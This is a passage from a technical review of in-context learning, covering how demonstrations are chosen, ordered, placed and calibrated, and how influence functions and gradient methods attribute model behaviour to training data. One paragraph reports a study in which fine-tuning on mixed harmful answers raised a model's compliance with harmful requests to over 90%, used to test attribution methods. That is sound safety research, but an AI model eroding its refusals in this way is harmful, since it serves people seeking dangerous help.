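For ordinary requests, which needed either the staff directory or the calendar, the most similar examples did nearly as well as the best alternative. For combined requests, which needed both, choosing examples for coverage led by more than 20 points when the pool contained 32 such requests. Four examples chosen for coverage did about as well as 24 chosen for similarity. But when the pool contained no combined requests, the drafting model got every answer wrong, so the program looked for the wrong parts.

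Variety alone was less useful than coverage. An unusual example adds little if the answer doesn't need the structures it contains. In a version with eight combined requests in the pool, prompts chosen by the determinantal point process contained 4,212 distinct structures, against 3,647 in those chosen for coverage. But they included only 76% of the structures in the right answer, compared with 87% for the coverage prompts, and Codex's accuracy was 44% with them and 53% with the coverage prompts.

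Levy and colleagues found that highly similar demonstrations can also encourage copying when a model is fine-tuned to use them. On geography questions that required new structures, a fine-tuned T5 model scored 83.8% without demonstrations, but 54.7% when it was trained and tested with the most similar demonstrations in its prompts. During that training, it could often copy large parts of the answer from one demonstration, so it did not learn to combine parts from several. The model scored 85.9% when it was trained on less similar demonstrations and tested with demonstrations chosen for coverage.

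### Scoring examples by trial

Similarity and variety are both indirect measures of an example's usefulness. Nguyen and Wong measured usefulness directly by testing random subsets drawn from a pool of 400 examples. They kept drawing until the examples had each appeared in at least 30 prompts on average, and tested every prompt on 200 validation questions. They then put the highest-scoring examples in a single prompt for all later questions. If each prompt holds 20 demonstrations, the testing takes at least 600 prompts and 120,000 model runs, but only once per task.

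Across all the models and tasks tested, this method had an average rank of 2.96 among seven methods, where 1 is best. Similarity ranked 4.33 and random choice 4.37. However, the similarity method chose one set of demonstrations that was close to the validation questions as a whole. Nearest-neighbour selection usually chooses new demonstrations for each query, so this result is only weak evidence of how well it works.

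Picking the examples with the highest scores can also select duplicates. Either of the two interchangeable sarcasm demonstrations lowers the error by eight points, but adding the second has no further effect. In random sets of 20 drawn from 400 examples, a prompt without one of them contains the other only about 5% of the time. Each therefore scores about 7.6 points, and the procedure is likely to select both.

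Directly measuring how demonstrations affect performance can still find good ones that similarity misses. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) compared demonstrations chosen for their effect on a robot's success at control tasks with demonstrations chosen for similarity. On seven tasks, the robot succeeded in 77.5% of new attempts with the most useful demonstrations, 65.7% with similar ones, 67.5% with random ones and 54.6% with the least useful. Over 19 tasks, similar and random demonstrations differed by only 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.2 to 4.5. The test used robot control policies rather than chatbots, but it shows that choosing by similarity can be no better than choosing at random, even when the choice of demonstrations matters a great deal.

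### When similar questions need different solutions

Choosing similar examples works well in many classification tasks because similar inputs tend to have the same label. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested one such task, detecting posts that promote illegal goods or services. Similar examples gave better results than random ones at almost every prompt length. The advantage was clearest with eight or fewer examples, where results with random ones varied widely.

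Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, compared the demonstrations most similar to the question with the least similar ones, using five models with 7 to 14 billion weights and up to 128 demonstrations. The most similar ones worked better for sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. For geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, where the demonstrations included worked reasoning, the most similar ones consistently did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set. Chung and colleagues argue that a worked solution to a similar-looking problem can lead the model towards the wrong method. Two questions about a triangle inside a circle, for instance, may need different methods if one asks for an angle and the other for an area.

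To check whether models used the reasoning in the geometry demonstrations, the researchers replaced every solution with a copy of the first one and left the questions and final answers unchanged. With 16 demonstrations, this did not lower either model's accuracy. With 128, Qwen3-8B fell from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B from 73.1% to 70.6%. The percentages imply a test of 479 problems, so the drops amount to only six and 12 problems. This suggests that the models made some use of the individual solutions, but that most of the demonstrations' benefit came from something else.

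Similarity to the model's own reasoning helped more. Demonstrations with reasoning the model had written itself outperformed those with solutions from the data set or a stronger model, even when some of the model's own final answers were wrong. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. The advantage was smaller for the stronger Qwen3 model.

### Does the choice still matter with hundreds of demonstrations?

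Early models could read only a few thousand tokens, so a prompt had room for few demonstrations. Later models can read hundreds of thousands or more. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether selecting demonstrations carefully still helped. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B 64 demonstrations per prompt on 18 data sets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification.

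Each selection method was tested against random choice 54 times, once for each combination of model and data set. Similar examples did significantly better in five cases and varied ones in seven, six of which were in classification. Choosing only difficult examples did significantly better in three cases, as did ordering examples from easy to hard. Even if selection had no effect, one to three of the 54 tests would probably show a significant improvement by chance.

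These counts don't prove that the methods were equally good. Baek and colleagues ran each translation and summarisation test only three times, which makes a small difference hard to detect. They also found that similar examples did particularly well when the prompt held few demonstrations, and that the advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

Redundancy can explain why. By their measure, 64 random examples already spanned more than 80% of the range of the full data set in almost every task. Suppose that a query needs one useful demonstration, and that a share p of the pool would do. The chance that n random examples include at least one is

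1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Useful share of the pool | 4 random examples | 64 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 47% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% | 18% | 86% |

When 5% of the pool is useful, selection matters a lot with four demonstrations but hardly at all with 64. When only one example in 1,000 is useful, a random set will often contain none, even with hundreds of demonstrations. Adding similar examples also helps less and less, since each is less similar to the query than the one before and may repeat what the prompt already shows.

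*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches. Each prompt contained the 20 examples most similar to the query and 30 to 180 random examples that stayed the same for every query. The model can process the fixed examples once and store the result, so each new query requires much less computation. Another version replaced the random examples with a varied set representing the main groups of test questions.

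They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on logical inference, question classification, school maths and choosing software tools, with up to 1,000 test questions per task. Both versions of the method matched the accuracy of purely similar demonstrations where those worked best, and exceeded it on inference and tool choice. They cost about half as much to run with 50 demonstrations and a tenth as much with 200, because attention doesn't have to compare the stored demonstrations with each other again. Comparing all 200 with each other takes 40,000 comparisons, but if 180 are already stored, the 20 new ones require only 20 × 200, or 4,000.

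The tasks differed in how long selecting similar demonstrations stayed useful as more were added. On question classification, which had 50 labels, accuracy with similar demonstrations hardly changed beyond 50 demonstrations, while accuracy with random ones was still rising between 150 and 200. If the labels were equally common, 50 random examples would have a 64% chance of including a given label, and 200 would have a 98% chance. On tool choice, similar demonstrations alone barely improved on zero-shot performance. Random ones helped, and combining the two worked better than using random ones alone.

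*Refract ICL* (Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about selection. Even with up to 2,000 demonstrations, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with similar examples than with random ones on ATIS, which contains requests for flight information, and BC5CDR, where the task is to mark the names of chemicals and diseases. On English-to-Japanese translation of software documentation, 100 random demonstrations gave a score of 0.56 out of 1, while 100 that shared the most distinctive words with the query gave 0.68. The gap was much smaller for spotting counterfactual statements, where random demonstrations gave 0.74 and similar ones 0.76.

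Baek and colleagues also tested translation with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but similar examples did not significantly beat random ones for any of their six languages. The texts may explain the difference. Software documentation often repeats terms and whole phrases, so a similar example may contain part of the required translation. This probably happens less in the general-purpose test that Baek and colleagues used. In the table's terms, the documentation task has a small share of highly useful examples, which a random set of 100 is likely to miss. The two papers also report results differently, as Baek and colleagues counted statistically significant wins, while Akula and colleagues compared scores without reporting significance tests.

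*Refract ICL* proposes a method that emphasises examples that are difficult for the model. The model first answers every demonstration zero-shot. The final prompt shows these answers beside the correct ones and repeats the demonstrations that the model got wrong. With 100 demonstrations chosen for word overlap and balanced across labels, the method changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on 11 data sets by −0.02 to +0.04. The gains were largest on tasks with few labels.

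Repeating examples seems to contribute little. When Akula and colleagues removed the repeated demonstrations, scores fell by 0.01 to 0.03 on five data sets and stayed the same on the other six. Similarly, Tong and colleagues found that the number of copies of an instruction had no detectable effect on small transformers. Golchin and colleagues argue that repeating an example can still help if it is relevant to the query. In their tests with a pool of only 100 examples, prompts that repeated some similar ones did about 3 to 6% better than prompts containing the whole pool once.

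### When the test questions change

Varied examples are useful only if they prepare the model for the questions it will be asked. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) studied this with nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether a path visits every point in a network exactly once, and how much money remains in a vending machine. The study collected 1.89 million predictions from each of four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE), using prompts with up to 100 examples.

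Average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations on seven of the nine tasks. Since 100 was the maximum, the true peak may be higher for some of them. Part of the improvement came from better formatting, because answers that broke the required format counted as wrong, and many did so when the prompt had two demonstrations and no instructions. With more demonstrations, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, unless De Wynter also scrambled the reasoning in the demonstrations.

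When a prompt contained many demonstrations, the choice of demonstrations mattered little, and shuffling them had only a small effect. In a test on GPT-4o, using only demonstrations with the negative label gave average accuracy at least as high as using the usual mixture, although the results varied more. Drawing new random demonstrations for every question lowered accuracy somewhat.

Changing the test questions did more harm. De Wynter generated the demonstrations and test questions from the same rules, then gradually changed how often different patterns appeared in the test questions. The rules stayed the same, but average accuracy fell as the two sets grew further apart. It fell about three times as steeply for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning as for plain demonstrations, even though reasoning prompts had the highest average accuracy on four tasks. As in Qiu and colleagues'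 tests with rewritten reviews, accurate demonstrations helped less when they didn't match the questions.

Performance also differed widely between related tasks. The models' best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 63% for checking a route through a maze, although a very simple kind of machine can solve both. De Wynter tested models from 2023 and 2024, excluding those trained to reason before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to score higher but still struggle when the test questions differ from the demonstrations. The tasks were also artificial, so the models could use little of the prior knowledge they can apply to ordinary language.

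## How much does the order of examples matter?

De Wynter found that shuffling a long list of demonstrations had only a small effect. Early studies of short lists found that the same four demonstrations could make a model highly accurate in one order and no better than guessing in another. Tests on newer models usually show differences of a few points, although some tasks and label words still cause much larger ones.

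If models followed Bayes' rule, order would seldom matter. The evidence from a set of demonstrations is the sum of their log-likelihood ratios, and a sum is the same in any order. Order would matter only if a possible explanation of the labels referred to it, such as the explanation that the labels in the film-review prompt alternate. If the user puts the two positive reviews next to each other, the second one breaks the pattern and adds 2.94 to the log-odds that labels follow opinions. But few real tasks have labels that depend on their position, so a large order effect in ordinary classification suggests that the model isn't following Bayes' rule.

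### The same four reviews in 24 orders

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took two positive and two negative sentences from SST-2 and tried all 24 orders on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%.

A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05 between GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights. No pattern of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, was consistently best. Size helped only on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 93.9% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points for classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

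### Three biases and a correction

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found similar swings and looked for their causes. A small GPT-3 model scored 88.5% with two demonstrations, a negative review followed by a positive one. When they swapped the reviews, it scored 51.3%.

They identified three biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the most common label in the prompt, and recency bias is a tendency to repeat labels near its end. After three positive reviews and then one negative review, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative. Common-token bias is a tendency to choose words that appear often in the original training data. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Of the three, only recency bias depends on order. Kossen and colleagues also found that models relied more on labels close to the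 query.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces a recency effect to attention heads that read the demonstrations and favour the later ones. Other heads, which the paper calls brakes, counteract them. With 12 demonstrations, the two sets of heads roughly cancelled out, so reordering the demonstrations did not change the average margin of the model's answers. The researchers predicted that fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes, but 400 training steps did not strengthen them.

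Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases usually shifted all of a model's predictions in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified far too many reviews as positive. Its accuracy would have been 94% if the threshold for "positive" had been a probability of 68% instead of 50%. Finding that threshold normally requires labelled data, but their method, contextual calibration, estimates it by replacing the query with a meaningless text such as "N/A". With a prompt containing two example reviews, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, whereas an unbiased model would give it 50%.

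The method then divides each label's probability by the probability it had for "N/A", and chooses the label with the higher result. If a real review gets 55% for "positive" and 45% for "negative", the results are

0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18

so the answer changes to "negative". This is the same as subtracting 0.48, the log-odds for "N/A", from the log-odds of every review.

With eight demonstrations, calibration raised the small GPT-3 model's accuracy on SST-2 from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest model scored 95.6% without calibration and 95.3% with it. Some of the biggest gains were unrelated to order. On the 14-topic task, calibration raised the largest model's zero-shot accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7%, and without demonstrations the model can't be biased towards the labels of the most recent ones. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied widely between orders after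 calibration, so order must do more than shift all the predictions by the same amount.

### Reordering the examples or replacing them

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of choosing different ones. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and measured accuracy with each set in ten orders. To make the orders comparable across sets, they sorted each set alphabetically, by label first in classification tasks, and then applied the same ten shuffles. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets in one order, averaged over the orders.

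They used 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and one commercial model. The abstract calls the commercial model GPT-5, but it was GPT-5-nano, a much smaller version. The average sensitivity was 0.0225 to selection and 0.0197 to order, or about two percentage points of accuracy each. These are the averages by task:

| Task | Order | Selection | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 2.7 points | 2.8 points | 1.01 |
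| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.15 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.20 |
| Places in the news | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.14 |
| Topics in the *New York Times* | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.97 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.58 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.33 |

The ratio averaged 1.09 for classification and 1.46 for the two maths tasks, where models write their own answers. The experimental design may explain part of that difference. If each set contains every label equally often, a given shuffle puts the labels in the same positions in every set. Replacing the examples then leaves the sequence of labels unchanged, while reordering them changes it, so recency bias increases only the measured sensitivity to order. This effect wouldn't arise in the maths tasks, because they have no fixed labels.

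Almost any change to a prompt alters a few borderline answers, whether it reorders the examples or replaces them, and this also pushes the ratio towards 1. Each test had 500 questions, so a standard deviation of two percentage points is only about ten answers.

These effects are much smaller than those reported in 2021, even allowing for the different measures. A standard deviation of two points implies a gap of about eight points between the best and worst of 24 orders, if the results follow a bell curve. Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 39 points with four reviews, from 54.3% to 93.4%. Li and colleagues used newer models and 8 to 28 demonstrations, and either difference could explain the smaller effects. Large effects still occur. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% on DBPedia but reached 64.3% with the best order. On the same task, GPT-5-nano had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across orders,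 compared with about one point on GSM8K.

### Random orders and grouped labels

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that random shuffling mattered less in long prompts than in short ones, but that grouping demonstrations by label lowered performance. *Seeing the Unseen* found the same two effects in detecting illegal promotions. When the researchers shuffled the demonstrations, the standard deviation of the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 4.8 points with 8 demonstrations, 1.5 with 16 and 0.6 with 64. But with 32 or more, grouping demonstrations by label noticeably lowered accuracy. Ending the prompt with illegal promotions also caused many more false alarms.

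A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the last demonstration has twice as much weight as the first, with the weights rising evenly in between, and there are two equally common labels. The table shows how far one label's share of the total weight moves from 50%:

| Demonstrations | Random order (standard deviation) | All of one label first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.2 points | 11.1 points |
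| 16 | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 8.5 |

In a long list in random order, both labels are likely to be well mixed near the end, so recency bias has little net effect. Grouping the examples by label prevents this mixing, however long the list is. The calculation predicts that grouping also does harm in short prompts, but random variation is larger in those prompts and may have hidden the effect.

Averaging works less well when there are many labels. With 13 categories, the standard deviation in *Seeing the Unseen* stayed between 1.3 and 1.8 points from 4 to 64 demonstrations. Even 64 demonstrations provide only about five per category. Lu and colleagues found no reliable decline with more demonstrations, but tested this only on GPT-2 models.

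### A smooth sequence of solutions

Order may have a different effect when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning. Chung and colleagues tested five random orders of the same demonstrations. As they added demonstrations, accuracy varied less between orders in classification tasks but more in reasoning tasks. They suggest that a model learns a method from a series of worked solutions and that abrupt changes of subject disrupt this learning.

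To measure how abrupt an order is, they encoded each demonstration, including its solution, as a point e in a high-dimensional space. The order then traces a path through these points. At each demonstration, the path turns by

θᵢ = the angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

The angle is zero if the path continues straight and 180 degrees if it doubles back. The sum of the angles is the order's curvature. Across three maths tasks, the correlation between curvature and accuracy was −0.55, so smoother orders tended to produce higher accuracy.

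Checking every order of 128 demonstrations is impossible, so Chung and colleagues used a route-planning shortcut that looks for short paths with gentle turns. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the original order and with the smooth one:

| Task | Model | 64, original | 64, smooth | 128, original | 128, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
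| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 65.1 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.3 | 87.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Detective stories | GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Detective stories | Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 75.3 |

The largest gain in the table, 5.4 points, amounts to about 26 more geometry problems answered correctly. Each gain of 2.6 points on detective stories amounts to only four more questions. The original order is also only one of many possible orders, and it may have happened to score lower than most.

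A better comparison tested the smooth order against one that kept neighbouring demonstrations similar but made the path turn sharply. The smooth order did better in all 16 tests, which covered two models, two maths tasks and four prompt lengths. However, its average advantage fell from 4.1 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.8 with 128. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that order matters more in longer reasoning prompts. Smoothness may help, but it probably isn't the main reason the variation between random orders grew.

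### Searching for a good order

Lu and colleagues proposed a way to find good orders without more labelled data. Bad orders often made a model give nearly every input the same label, so the researchers looked for orders that produced a balanced mix. They had the model write some new inputs, then recorded what share p of these inputs got each label under each order of the demonstrations. From these shares they calculated the entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the labels. A 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. Choosing orders with high entropy raised the largest GPT-2 model's average on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, not far below the 86.1% it reached with the best orders. The method only makes sense for tasks with a fixed set of labels that are all reasonably common.

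A developer with labelled data can test orders directly. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders on up to 1,000 labelled questions and kept the best one. On new questions, it reached about 99% of the best order's accuracy in classification and over 95% in tasks with open answers. These percentages overstate the benefit of choosing an order, because the average order was often already close to the best. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.9% with the average order, 61.3% with the chosen one and 62.5% with the best one.

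The best order of examples for one maths task, GSM8K, did not help on another, MATH. Over nine models, accuracy on MATH averaged 14.8% with random orders, 18.8% with the best order for MATH and 14.5% with the best order for GSM8K. This isn't surprising, because each order was a rearrangement of an alphabetical list, and examples at the same position in the two tasks' lists are unrelated.

*PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses early results to guide the search for a good order. It gives each demonstration a score θ and fills the first position by choosing a demonstration with probability proportional to e^θ. It fills each later position the same way from the demonstrations that remain. If demonstrations A, B and C have e^θ values of 4, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The method draws many orders, tests them on labelled questions, keeps the best fifth and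 adjusts the scores to make similar orders more likely. After several rounds, it tests a final batch of orders on separate questions and picks the best one.

Batorski and Swoboda tested a new method for ordering demonstrations on only two models. With 32 demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 76.3% on five classification tasks in the original order, 78.0% after a random search of the same size and 79.9% with the best version of the method. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 74.3%, 76.0% and 76.9%. Random search therefore provided about half of the gain for Llama and nearly two thirds for Qwen. A more complex version of the method, which can learn that one demonstration should follow another, did about as well as the simple one. The method needs labelled data and a new search for every task.

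They also found that the entropy methods barely improved on the original order. This may not be a fair test, because they describe those methods as favouring confident predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues designed them to avoid overconfident and one-sided ones.

### Where to put the whole block

A developer can also move the whole block of demonstrations without changing their order. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed a block of five demonstrations at the start or end of the system prompt (the developer's general instructions), or at the start or end of the user's message. They tested ten open models with up to 72 billion weights on eight tasks.

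The start of the system prompt was usually the best place for demonstrations. Putting them there raised average accuracy on MMLU by 18 points over zero-shot. The end of the user's message was usually the worst place, and moving demonstrations there from the start of the message changed over 30% of answers in question answering without making them more accurate. But this move also puts the demonstrations after the query, so the message ends with an answered example instead of the question. That probably disrupts the format as well as changing the position.

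Larger models were generally less sensitive to where the examples were placed, but they didn't always do best with the same position as small ones. On GSM8K, moving the block of examples from the start of the system prompt to the end of the user's message cut the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% for the version with 70 billion. The paper gives several figures for the largest effect on accuracy, ranging from 6 to 50 points, so its results for particular tasks are a better guide than its headline numbers.

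### Label words that no order can fix

Sometimes a model gives the same label to nearly every query, however the demonstrations are arranged. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of label words, four arrangements and up to 30 demonstrations. It used five models, each with about eight or nine billion weights. Two were ordinary language models, and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

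With "circle" and "square" as labels, all five models nearly always answered "circle". Before seeing any demonstrations, they already gave it an average probability of 70 to 83%. In about three quarters of all collapsed cases, the model's zero-shot preference was for the label that later took over. But demonstrations can also cause a collapse towards a label the model didn't initially prefer. In a safety task, one diffusion model leaned slightly towards "safe" zero-shot, but answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 tests with at least four demonstrations.

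The choice of label words could matter more than the task. Guo and Yuan relabelled the same film reviews with ten pairs of opposites. With eight demonstrations in alternating order, all five models handled "strong" and "weak", but four of them answered "kind" almost every time when the labels were "kind" and "cruel". A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from one that guesses at random.

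Where the preference was weaker, order could determine which label the models gave most often. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", three models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time when the labels alternated, but all five mostly answered "modern" when the demonstrations were grouped by label.

Recency bias can't explain the results with alternating labels. When the labels were "true" and "false", Llama-3 favoured "true" after an even number of demonstrations, which ended with "false", and favoured "false" after an odd number, which ended with "true". A model would do this if it were continuing the alternating pattern, as in the film-review example.

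Calibration repaired some of these failures. Among 45 collapsed cases with eight demonstrations, the method of Zhao and colleagues restored a balance between the two labels in 16. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds over all the test queries, did so in all 45. That is nearly guaranteed on a balanced test, so the change in accuracy is more informative. Accuracy recovered in 36 cases but not in the other nine, because in those the model's log-odds no longer distinguished the two kinds of query.

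## How are influential training examples found, and do the scores hold up?

Retraining a model to test each example takes too much computation, so researchers use gradients to estimate the result. They can often use the resulting influence scores to find training examples relevant to a behaviour, but the scores are much less reliable for predicting what happens when a developer deletes those examples or gives them more weight.

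### Giving one example slightly more weight

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on N examples until the average error stopped falling. At that point the examples' gradients cancel out, so no small change to the weights would lower the average error. The developer wants to know how much one example contributes to a behaviour, such as the log probability that the model refuses a certain request.

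Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, start by giving that example slightly more weight in training. This adds a small number ε times the example's error to the average error. The model's weights then shift in the direction that makes the example's answer more probable. As they shift, the error on the rest of the data starts to rise, which pushes them back, and they settle where the two forces balance. The curvature H measures how quickly this resistance grows as the weights move. The total movement is

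Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's error and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature. To find the effect on the behaviour f, we multiply this movement by the behaviour's own gradient ∇f. Dividing by ε then gives the influence score, in the form used by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*:

influence score = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour.

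Consider a model with only two weights. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the behaviour's gradient is (2, 1). The table compares two training examples:

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the example's error | (−4, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Movement of the weights, divided by ε | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Influence score | 2 | 1 |
| Score without the curvature | 8 | 1 |

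Example A's gradient is four times as large as B's, but the curvature for A's weight is also four times as large, so the two examples move their weights equally far. A's score is twice B's only because the behaviour depends twice as much on A's weight. Without the curvature, each score is the dot product of the example's gradient and the behaviour's gradient, with the sign reversed, and A looks eight times as influential as B.

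Deleting an example corresponds to setting ε to −1/N. With 1,000 training examples, the score predicts that deleting A would lower f by 0.002 and that doubling its weight would raise f by the same amount. But the formula is exact only for an infinitely small ε, because it holds the gradients and curvature fixed when both change as the model's weights move. It also assumes that training has converged, whereas fine-tuning often stops after one or two passes through the data.

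### Shortcuts for models with billions of weights

The curvature of a model with seven billion weights is a table with 49 billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation manageable by treating each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the signal that enters through the weight multiplied by how strongly the error responds to the output that the weight feeds. EK-FAC summarises the signals in one table and the responses in another, and treats the signals and responses as unrelated.

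For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 281 trillion entries with about 34 million. The two tables give the main directions in which the layer's weights can move. EK-FAC then uses the training examples' actual gradients to estimate the curvature in each direction, which corrects some of the error from treating signals and responses as unrelated.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature altogether. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, derive it from a single training step. If a step of size η on a candidate example changes the weights by −η times its gradient, the error on a target question changes by about

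−η × (question's gradient · candidate's gradient)

Training on the candidate should therefore reduce the error if the two gradients point in similar directions. Many methods use the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate. In the two-weight case the cosines are 0.89 for A and 0.45 for B, once we reverse the sign as before. Their ratio matches that of the influence scores only because of the numbers in this example.

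The best-known method of this kind is LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) ran it in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 random candidates with LoRA and saved a checkpoint, or copy of the weights, after each of four passes through the data. At each checkpoint, they computed a gradient for every target question and every candidate. For the candidates, they used the gradient as rescaled by Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients.

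These gradients contain many millions of numbers, so LESS compresses each one to 8,192 by random projection. Each new number is a sum of all the old ones with randomly chosen plus and minus signs, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. The score is then

score = Σₜ ηₜ × cos(question's gradient, candidate's rescaled gradient)

where ηₜ is the average step size in the stage of training before checkpoint t.

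LESS still has to compute a gradient for every candidate at every checkpoint. This took at least 97% of the total computation for selection and fine-tuning across the budgets that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their method, LESSER, uses only the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. For each word in the answer, this gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the target values (1 for the correct word, 0 for all others), multiplied by the internal state. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 40%, for example, the difference for that word is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. An ordinary run of the model provides both the probabilities and the internal state, so the gradients take 9.7 times less computation than with LESS.

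### Whether the top-scored examples are relevant

A simple check on any of these methods is to read the examples it ranks highest. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to find the training texts that most influenced a model's answer to a maths problem about babysitting pay. One of the highest-scored texts was about German politics, and a human rater saw no connection. But a text can affect a model in ways a reader wouldn't notice, so a better test needs examples whose effect is already known.

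Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* by mixing harmful answers into harmless fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on a mixture raised Llama-2-7B's compliance rate from 0.24% to 90.5%, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. The harmful examples as a group clearly caused the increase. The researchers then took harmful responses from the fine-tuned model and checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first.

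With 20 harmful examples among 250, a random pick would be harmful 8% of the time. The top picks of three gradient-based methods were harmful 0.1 to 7.3% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 10 to 21% for Mistral-7B. For a response about insider trading, one method's top pick was an answer about recycling paper. Comparing the model's internal states worked far better, and the top pick was harmful 97.7% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 96% for Mistral-7B.

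But comparing internal states was less successful at finding all the harmful examples. For Mistral-7B, the 20 examples this method ranked highest included only about three of them on average. The test also favoured methods based on similarity, because the right answers were by design the training examples that most resembled the response. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so a more accurate estimate of curvature might still perform better.

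### Choosing examples for a target task

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. In targeted data selection, a developer starts with a few target questions and their answers, then searches a large pool for the most useful training examples.

Nayak and colleagues tested this with a pool of about 198,000 instructions and responses and five tasks: reasoning, programming, school maths, multilingual questions, and academic subjects. Each task had 8 to 81 target questions. They divided the pool into ten bands by how close the examples were to the target questions, then trained a separate copy of Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band.

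When LESS measured closeness, the error on the target questions rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. Two measures that need less compute, one based on the model's internal states and the other on a separate encoder, predicted the error poorly, and in some cases their farthest band gave the lowest error.

However, a lower error on the target questions did not always mean more correct answers on the test. The encoder's nearest band beat LESS's nearest band on four of the five tasks, although its error on the target questions was much higher. This may be partly because the error depends on the probability of one particular wording, while most of these tests check only the final answer or whether a program works.

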